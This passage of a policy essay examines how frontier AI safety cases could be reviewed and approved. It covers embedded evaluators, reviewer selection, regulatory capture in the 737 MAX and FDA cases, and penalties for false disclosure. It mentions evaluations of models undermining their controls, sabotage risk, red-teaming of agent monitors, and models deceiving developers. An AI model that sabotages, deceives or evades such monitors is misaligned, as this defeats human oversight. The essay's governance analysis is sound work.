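A month later, OpenAI announced its own scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations, each with a narrower task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of the evaluator's people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. This resembles a safety case review because Apollo will test specific claims, such as that training did not reward subversion and that monitors would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for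 misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

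| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | What the developer can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Trade secrets, security details and similar material; officials can challenge redactions |
| AVERI proposal | Not settled; standard terms would limit shopping around | Sensitive details; boards, executives and sometimes regulators would see the full report |
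| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Information in categories agreed beforehand; METR can criticise redactions |
| OpenAI and its four assessors | OpenAI | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI will not confirm |

Companies pick the evaluators in both voluntary schemes, and no law stops them from declining to renew the arrangement. They can influence even evaluators they don't pay. METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits. An organization that studies frontier models cannot do much of its work without access to them. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

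*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The criticism of METR's legal power is fair. But METR's disclosure gives readers information that most reviewers' clients never get, and publication can embarrass a company even if the reviewer has no authority over it.

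Other evaluators have commercial ties. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has reason to want the public to trust the technology. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

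Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. An approval authority could give the findings more weight by requiring evaluators to report to it directly.

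### What METR's reviews contain

METR had reviewed Anthropic's documents for a year before its staff began working inside the company. METR lists reviews of two reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would covertly act against the company. The first appeared in October 2025, and the second, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, after Anthropic had released the model. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

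METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) examines the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with models automating research and development. It lists the private evidence METR used: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion depends on such evidence.

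Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the expected changes. METR published both versions, with an appendix listing the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed while it dealt with the company. Talks with a developer can correct a reviewer's mistakes but can also soften a report, so an authority could require every reviewer to publish both versions and list the differences.

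METR also compared companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A reviewer that examines four companies in the same period can notice when one discloses less than the others.

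These reviews are detailed and candid, but they do not show whether METR would stay independent under an approval regime, because no launch had to wait for METR's approval. If an unfavourable review had cost Anthropic $250 million a month, as a delay would cost M's company, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to choose a different reviewer.

### Random assignment with few reviewers

An authority that wanted to assign reviewers at random would have few to choose from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. By that count, the team that Apollo is sending to OpenAI would be about a third of its staff. The White House's 31 December deadline for developers to hire external auditors will make available reviewers even scarcer.

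Yet a small pool of reviewers provides most of the benefit. If the authority assigns the reviewer, M's company can no longer reward a favourable report with another contract, and the $16 million difference disappears even if only two firms are available. Drawing the firm at random also prevents officials from favouring one known to be lenient.

A small pool causes a different problem, because the reviewers will vary widely in skill. Suppose five reviewers have a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of finding a serious fault in M's safety case. Developers may also have good reasons to object to a particular reviewer, such as a recent leak, so the rules might let each side reject one.

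| How the choice is made | Chance that the reviewer finds the fault |
|---|---|
| The company picks the weakest reviewer | 10% |
| Random draw | 50% |
| Random draw after the company rejects the strongest | 40% |
| Random draw after the company rejects the strongest and the authority the weakest | 50% |
| The authority picks the strongest reviewer | 90% |

A single rejection does little harm, but three would leave only the two weakest reviewers and lower the chance to 20%. The table also shows that a random draw does worse than appointing the best reviewer. An authority that knows which reviewer is best should therefore appoint it, provided that the developer has no influence over the appointment. Otherwise, the authority can raise the average by refusing licences to the weakest reviewers before the draw.

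Specialization reduces the pool further. Apollo concentrates on deception by models and SecureBio on biological risks, so drawing SecureBio to examine M's hacking skills would waste time. The authority could draw a lead reviewer and then a specialist for each type of risk. Where only one competent specialist exists, no draw is possible, but the authority can still appoint that specialist and set the fee.

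The strongest objection to assigning reviewers is that they could expose trade secrets. An auditor at a Gujarat textile plant saw little that a competitor would pay for, but a reviewer of M might learn how the company trained a billion-dollar model and might review a competitor's model the following year. Companies now accept outside reviewers partly because they choose people they trust.

Random assignment doesn't have to increase the number of people who see a developer's secrets. The authority could require every reviewer in the pool to pass security checks before the draw, and only the reviewer drawn would enter the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site work under strict confidentiality agreements, or splitting the audit so that no team sees everything. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so these competitors apparently consider the risk of leaks manageable,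 at least with a reviewer they chose. A developer that wants to reject a reviewer on security grounds should have to explain the danger to the authority.

If the authority drew new reviewers for each of a company's twenty filings a year, they would have little time to learn how the company works. Reviewers who served a term of two or three years could use what they learn, and the authority would draw again when the term ended. It should not let the developer's opinion of a reviewer affect that draw.

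Even then, the company would have some influence, because a reviewer may hope for a job there, where salaries are far higher. A long ban on such moves would deter some of the few qualified people from becoming reviewers. For people moving the other way, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

An authority that can't yet assign every reviewer could start with back-checks, in which a second body repeats part of the review. M's company would keep the reviewer it chose, but the authority would draw the second body and pay it from a levy on developers. A levy of 0.1% of M's first-year sales would raise $3 million, enough to pay ten people $25,000 a month each for a year. Public institutes could do some of this work, although they too depend on developers for access. The FRONTIER Act already provides for charging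 large developers fees to fund a public register, so charging them for back-checks would be a modest addition.

The evidence from Gujarat only tentatively supports using back-checks alone, and a lenient reviewer would still attract clients. The authority would therefore have to make back-check results affect a reviewer's chances of future work. It could publish each reviewer's error rate and suspend reviewers that repeatedly confirm false claims. A developer that hired a lenient reviewer would then risk losing it halfway through an application.

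## Pressure on the authority that decides

An authority can accept a safety case despite an unfavourable report from an independent reviewer, even if its officials are not corrupt. They depend on the developer for access to the model and for much of the knowledge needed to understand it. They also hear far more about wrongly delaying a model than about wrongly accepting one. A company that has to wait for a decision complains the same week, often to a minister. If officials accept an unsafe model, the harm may come years later, and people may never trace it back to them.

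Suppose that accepting an unsafe system does society 19 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. An official who weighed the errors this way would accept a system once she was 95% sure it was safe. In general, if she treats a wrongful acceptance as r times as bad as a wrongful refusal, she accepts once her confidence reaches r/(1 + r). Now suppose that critics attack her for every wrongful refusal but for only one wrongful acceptance in ten. To her, a wrongful acceptance is then only 1.9 times as bad, and her threshold falls to 66%. In the earlier example, 70% of systems were safe before anyone tested them, so she would accept every application unread.

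### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate safety findings to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 45 FAA staff oversaw the unit of about 1,500 people that did this work. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

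The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal surface on the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move that surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now set it off repeatedly. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

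Boeing did not fully update its safety assessments after the change. A team of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The team thought the FAA would probably have examined the system more closely if the agency's technical staff had known the details. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the wider limits, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

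A separate group of FAA officials decided how much training pilots needed, and they dealt mainly with Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner. Boeing badly wanted to avoid simulator training, having promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. In November 2016 Forkner wrote to a colleague that MCAS was running wild in the simulator at low speed, and added, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". That month he joked in an email about "jedi-mind tricking regulators" abroad into accepting the training the FAA had accepted. He later asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed.

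In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and concealment, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure. The staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists to side with Boeing, for example over shielding the rudder cables from fragments of a broken engine. Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report and thought the certification system needed repair, not replacement.

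After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS, if left unrepaired, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing rewrote the software, believing that its instructions to pilots on how to respond to a false activation would contain the risk. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would have imposed an immediate, visible cost on Boeing and the airlines, whereas the 15 crashes were only an estimate.

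In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. The Justice Department blamed two technical pilots and said that senior management had not facilitated the deception. Prosecutors then tried one of the pilots, Forkner, for fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him within hours. The verdict fits the rest of the record, which shows that the FAA could misunderstand the aircraft without any one person deceiving it.

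Three weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress's changes to the law made it harder for the FAA to refuse to delegate work to manufacturers. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and manufacturers face penalties for pressuring them. The FAA also may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. It still delegates some work, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

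An AI authority would probably have to delegate more than the FAA did, because it would have fewer experts and the model would run on the developer's computers. It could apply the same limit as the 2020 law. M's engineers could run the 200 hacking exercises and report the scores, but the authority would decide for itself whether a hundred attempts at each exercise were enough. It should also check which of its officials the developer tells about each change. If one official hears about M's longer memory and another about its new browsing tool, neither may see the risk of combining them.

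### Approvals just before a deadline

Until 1992, drug companies often waited more than two years for a decision from the FDA. Congress then let the agency charge the companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to act on 90% of applications within a fixed time, initially twelve months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. A refusal counted as acting, and a drug did not win approval automatically if the agency was late. But Congress had to renew the fees every five years, so a poor record on deadlines threatened reviewers' jobs.

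Daniel Carpenter, who has since questioned whether drug-style approval suits AI, studied the effects with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Their 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* used records of new drugs submitted from 1950 to 2005. The deadlines had clearly changed the timing of approvals, which now piled up in the last weeks before each deadline. The team then compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs approved at any other time:

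| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the interval is wide, and the figure could be between 2.6% and 36%.

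Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA disputed the result in a letter to the journal. They wrote that Carpenter's team had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own data did not support the conclusion. Carpenter's team corrected its data and replied that the association remained. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer analysis, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. They suggested that deadlines cut short discussion late in the review, including with outside advisers.

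Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they might reach the deadline more often and also cause more problems later, even if nobody rushed. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer. Because the study was observational, it cannot rule out every such difference. It is moderate evidence that a deadline can make a review less strict even when missing it does not lead to automatic approval.

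### Access that depends on goodwill

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023, but it has no legal powers and so depends on companies to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but note that it cannot compel a company to share a model.

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute lost some of its access to unreleased models. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the company had left the institute out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. Later that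 month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had checked them. Its explanation was "Because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The institute lost and regained its access in about five weeks without any change in British law.

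Testers who know they can lose access have a reason to avoid offending the developer, although nothing in these reports suggests that Anthropic was punishing the institute for a harsh finding. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the institute's assessment of a model differs from their own.

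An approval regime would solve part of this problem, because a developer that refused access could not launch. The strength of that threat depends on the size of the market. Suppose Britain provided 4% of M's sales, or $10 million a month, and a British demand for more tests would delay the worldwide launch by a month, at a cost of $250 million. The company would lose less by launching everywhere else and leaving Britain out for two years, which would cost $240 million. British ministers would then have to explain why their voters could not use M, and would probably press the authority to relent. Several countries that agreed on common tests would be much harder to leave out.

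### Staff who come from developers and go to them

The people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked for frontier developers. When the same committee took evidence on 13 October, its witnesses included Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist, and has since co-founded an organisation called Resolution. Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to the witness list for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). He sits in the House of Lords and was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street. Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) advised him on the role under the rules for former ministers, which normally bar them from lobbying the government for two years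 after they leave office.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute has attracted top technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. Keeping them is harder. If a third of its experts left each year, only 30% of today's experts would remain after three years, so a developer's staff would often remember an earlier application better than the authority's staff would.

The prospect of a better-paid job may also influence officials before they leave. Suppose a reviewer earns £100,000 and a developer would pay her £400,000. Over four years, she would earn an extra £1.2 million there. If a reputation for being reasonable raises her chance of an offer by ten percentage points, that reputation is worth £120,000 to her, more than a year's salary.

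Research on such moves has mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the law on financial markets. Those who later joined law firms had generally been tougher while in government, perhaps because employers were impressed by a record of winning difficult cases. The results may differ because of what outsiders can observe. Lawyers win or lose in public, so being tough lets them show their skill to employers, but when an official does a company a favour by accepting a weak safety case, nobody else notices.

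In September 2026, Britain had a dispute over one person holding roles at an AI developer and a public agency at the same time. Matt Clifford, the architect of the government's AI strategy and a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with public money. On 2 September it became public that he was joining Anthropic, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan that this created a "clear conflict of interest". In her letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal (staying out of particular decisions).

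Clifford decided on 6 September to resign. Jones's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Onwurah called the decision right but said important questions remained. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies.

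The science minister replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed terms in August under which he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November under stricter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the terms. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger processes for handling conflicts of interest, but he did not say which conflicts recusal could not solve.

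Neither committee alleged that Clifford had favoured Anthropic, and ARIA does not approve models. Still, the arrangement, which officials had accepted privately for weeks, ended four days after it became public. An authority that approves models should therefore publish such terms before they take effect. Recusal would also work less well at such an authority than at a funding agency. An official with ties to one developer could stay out of that developer's applications, but decisions about its few competitors, or about the tests that every developer must pass, would affect the developer almost as much.

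A cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for a developer they oversaw, makes a future job there less valuable. In the example, a two-year ban would cost the reviewer £600,000 in extra pay, which might deter her from joining the authority at all. The authority could pay her normal salary during the ban, which would cost £200,000, far less than the $8 million or so that M should earn in a day. Paying her more while she is in office would also help, by narrowing the pay gap that makes the developer's job tempting.

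### When time runs out

Under the American drug law of 1938, a new drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, and the FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. She repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, and each time the company had to resubmit, which restarted the 60 days. The company complained to her superiors, but she was still asking for data when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. A less stubborn official would have let the deadline pass. The drug harmed thousands of children elsewhere, while *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the US at 17. In 1962 Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold.

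Some current proposals repeat the older design. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an American framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement would then bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

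A developer can exploit a rule that lets a model go on sale if the authority misses its deadline. Suppose the authority has one qualified team, which takes ten days over each application, and the law gives it 60 days to decide. If eight developers file in the same week, the team finishes six applications in time and the other two models go on sale unreviewed. A developer with a weak safety case could try to be one of those two by filing last, or by attaching 3,000 pages of test records and answering questions slowly.

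If the default is refusal, the same developer gains from a short, clear case and quick answers. The last of the eight gets its decision on day 80, and the extra 20 days would cost M's company about $167 million. Honest applicants would also bear the cost of delays. Companies would demand more reviewers, which would help as long as the authority can hire them.

Refusal by default also lets officials avoid a decision by doing nothing. The law could let a developer ask a court to order a decision, but never an acceptance. It could also require a late authority to publish the questions it has not resolved. The FDA's experience suggests that deadlines would still rush officials. To reduce this pressure, an authority could allow one extension per application, publish the reason for it, and not count it as a missed deadline when evaluating staff.

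### Money, reasons and second opinions

An authority's income should not rise when it accepts a model. A levy on the sales of accepted models, such as the 0.1% suggested earlier for back-checks, would bring in $3 million if officials accepted M and nothing if they refused. A levy of 0.3% on M's $1 billion training cost would raise the same amount whatever they decided. FDA applicants pay when they file, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the agency negotiates the terms of the fees with industry before each five-year renewal. Legislators could instead fix the levy for ten years and let the authority keep a reserve, so that a hostile minister or an unhappy industry could not quickly cut off its funding.

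Publishing reasons gives officials some protection when they refuse. For decades the FDA kept most of its refusal letters confidential, and companies could describe them as they liked. In 2015, Peter Lurie and FDA colleagues compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements. The announcements included only 14% of the agency's statements about what was wrong, and in 18% of cases the company announced nothing. The FDA began publishing large numbers of the letters in 2025.

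An AI authority should publish its reasons for accepting a safety case as well, including the strongest remaining doubt and why officials thought it tolerable. An official who has to write that M's testers made one attempt at each exercise, and that she thought this enough, may reconsider. Developers will study the published reasons to learn what officials like. The authority can limit this by explaining which doubts mattered without endorsing particular wording.

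A second panel can make acceptance harder or easier, depending on which decisions it reviews. Suppose the first panel accepts 12% of unsafe systems and 95% of safe ones, and the second is equally accurate and makes its errors independently.

| Rule | Unsafe systems accepted | Safe systems accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One panel decides | 12% | 95% |
| Both panels must accept | 1.4% | 90% |
| Developer may appeal a refusal to the second panel | 23% | 99.8% |

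A right of appeal that only developers can use nearly doubles the share of unsafe systems that are approved. Counter-case authors, or the authority's own dissenting staff, should therefore be able to appeal against an acceptance. Requiring both panels to accept will help less in practice, because both would rely on the same documents from the developer and tend to miss the same faults.

Having one body advise and another decide protects technical findings from political pressure over delays. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a government accountable to Parliament and informed by research to decide what risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute could then report that M solves 35 of the hardest exercises, and would not have to consider how a refusal would affect investment. A minister would weigh that finding against the effect on investment and answer for the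 result.

Ministers are easier to lobby than testers, and they can ignore advice. In November 2020, an FDA advisory panel voted on the main question about the effectiveness of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted against the drug, one was uncertain and none voted in favour. The FDA approved it the following June, and three of the advisers resigned. Two congressional committees later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen. The advisers could not stop the approval, but everyone could see that the agency had overruled them, and many hospitals and insurers declined to use or pay for the drug. By contrast, passengers could not have known that FAA managers had overruled their specialists on the 737 MAX. Whoever advises the minister therefore needs the right to publish that advice before the decision, with any security details removed.

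### Refusing too much

Many economists have the opposite worry, that approval authorities refuse or delay too much. A patient harmed by an approved drug can appear before Congress, but somebody who died waiting for a good drug usually never knew it existed. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of synthetic human insulin in 1982, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor refused to sign, worried about how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Miller got someone more senior to sign while the supervisor was on holiday.

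Faster drug reviews can save lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews that began in 1992 had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs. The deadlines may therefore have increased the number of dangerous drugs approved and still have done good overall. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat concluded in 2019 that using one standard for all drugs is too strict for some and too lenient for others. The usual trial allows a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug. They thought up to about 28% would be right for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and under 2% for prostate cancer.

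In early 2024, a House of Lords committee raised a similar worry about AI. It warned that Britain could miss an "AI goldrush" because the government paid too much attention to exaggerated threats to human existence, according to IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The committee wanted more attention to near-term risks such as cyberattacks.

Whether officials are more likely to refuse too much or accept too much depends on who can see the harm and who can complain. They tend to refuse too much when accidents are quick, visible and easy to trace to an approval, and when the people who lose from a refusal are scattered. They tend to accept too much when harm is slow or hard to trace and one rich applicant bears the cost of delay. Before a disaster, frontier AI closely matches the conditions for accepting too much. Few companies apply, each loses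 hundreds of millions of dollars a month by waiting, and ministers fear falling behind other countries. If M helped someone break into a hospital, investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used.

A visible incident can reverse this within days. Reports of bypassed safeguards were enough for the Commerce Department to issue its June order against Anthropic. On 30 November, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that hackers who targeted the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week had apparently used AI, according to The Straits Times. An official deciding on a new hacking-capable model that week would have found it much easier to refuse than a month earlier, even if the model was safer than those already on sale.

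An authority could reduce both errors by keeping a record of each. For every acceptance, officials would write down their estimate of the chance of serious harm, and an outside body would later compare those estimates with incidents and back-checks. If a developer released a refused model in another country, officials would track what happened. Catastrophes are too rare to test the estimates directly, so the comparison would have to use lesser events, such as failed safeguards. Officials could also accept M for a thousand vetted customers before allowing general release, which costs the company less than refusal and produces evidence for the next decision.

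## Penalties, liability and disclosure after approval

Once the authority has accepted M, the company earns about $8 million a day from it. If somebody later discovers a false statement in the safety case, the law may make the company pay for it. A company that expects this has reason to write a more honest case.

### When a false statement pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders compare what an offence brings in with the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. On that reasoning, a false or slanted safety case pays when

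gain from acceptance > chance of detection × penalty.

A developer's gain from a false safety case is what it earns beyond what an honest case would have earned. If an honest case for M would have won acceptance a month later, after more tests, the false one is worth a month's sales, or $250 million. If the honest case would have failed, the false one is worth up to $3 billion.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day that a violation continues as a separate one. A single false statement that stands for 100 days could therefore cost a developer at most $100 million, or an expected $20 million if the chance of detection is 20%. Saving a month is worth $250 million to M's company, so it would still gain $150 million from the lie if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, only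 a penalty above $1.25 billion would make the lie unprofitable.

Even the smallest developers in the bill's top tier could afford the fine. The tier starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $417 million a quarter. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine of $100 million is about 22 days' revenue, and the expected fine of $20 million is about 5% of its quarterly revenue.

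A court might count ten false statements as ten violations, which would raise the ceiling to $1 billion, but officials would have to prove each one. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would be $90 million if M were the company's only product, which is similar to the ceiling for a single violation.

### Proving that somebody knew

The bill requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. In that report, the developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" about any required subject. The rule exempts statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

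The words "false impression" could cover a true statement that misleads, such as the company's report that M solved 9 of 200 exercises under its standard protocol. If an engineer had written an email about leaving out better scores from later attempts, officials would have a good case. A team that sincerely thought one attempt was enough would not have broken the rule, and it could call its belief reasonable because other developers also allow one attempt. A penalty for knowing falsehood, like a high application cost, deters only people who know they have something to hide.

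Silence is even harder to punish. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a rule on what companies tell investors covered half-truths but not pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert has told a half-truth, while a child who tells them nothing has made a pure omission. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by requiring developers to disclose the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment they carry out under their own safety frameworks. A developer could still run a potentially damaging test outside its framework and never disclose it.

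An authority can narrow the gap further by asking exact questions, such as how many times anyone at the company ran this test on any version of M, what the highest score was, who obtained it, and with which tools. A developer that wants to hide its later attempts then has to give a false number, and that is far easier to prove than that it created a false impression.

The bill has a stricter rule for the report that the largest developers must send the government after each outside assessment. They face the same fines for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report, even without proof that anyone knew about it. But the report mostly summarises the verifier's findings, which the verifier has already sent to officials. The stricter rule would do more good if it covered the developer's own account of its tests.

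### Withdrawing approval

Losing the right to sell M would hurt the company far more than a fine. If the authority withdrew its acceptance after 100 days, the company would lose the remaining 265 days of first-year sales, about $2.2 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is about $436 million, more than the $250 million a month's head start is worth.

The threat of lost sales weakens as the model ages. In the twelfth month, the company has at most $250 million of M's first-year sales left to lose, and M's successor may already be on sale. If the company has published M's weights (the numbers that make it work), people will keep using their copies whatever the authority decides.

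Officials may also be reluctant to use the power, because after a year hospitals and banks may depend on M, and switching it off would harm innocent people. The authority therefore needs smaller steps that it would be willing to take, such as closing M to new customers or disabling the tool that lets M run programs.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, although it creates no approval that could be withdrawn. An order could apply to particular users or purposes. By default it would also cover modified versions, so the company could not escape it by slightly retraining and renaming M. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order would cost up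 to $10 million a day, which is more than M earns, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

Under this bill, a company would lose by defying an order but might still gain from the false statement that led to it. The Secretary would also have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas an approval regime could put the burden of proof on the company. If M's case rests on a test that turns out to be worthless, the authority could withdraw acceptance without showing that disaster is imminent, and the company would have to produce a better argument.

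### Bad news after acceptance

A developer keeps learning about its model after release, and some of what it learns will undermine the accepted safety case. The FRONTIER Act puts the main duty to report this on the outside verifier, although the developer's engineers will usually see the evidence first. The verifier must tell the government and the developer at the same time, within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

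The developer has a narrower duty to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. The term covers theft of or tampering with the model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk. Suppose M's engineers discover in March that the model solves 35 of the 40 hardest hacking exercises when it gets a hundred attempts. The discovery would invalidate the company's safety case, but this duty would not require the company to report it, because it is not a critical safety incident.

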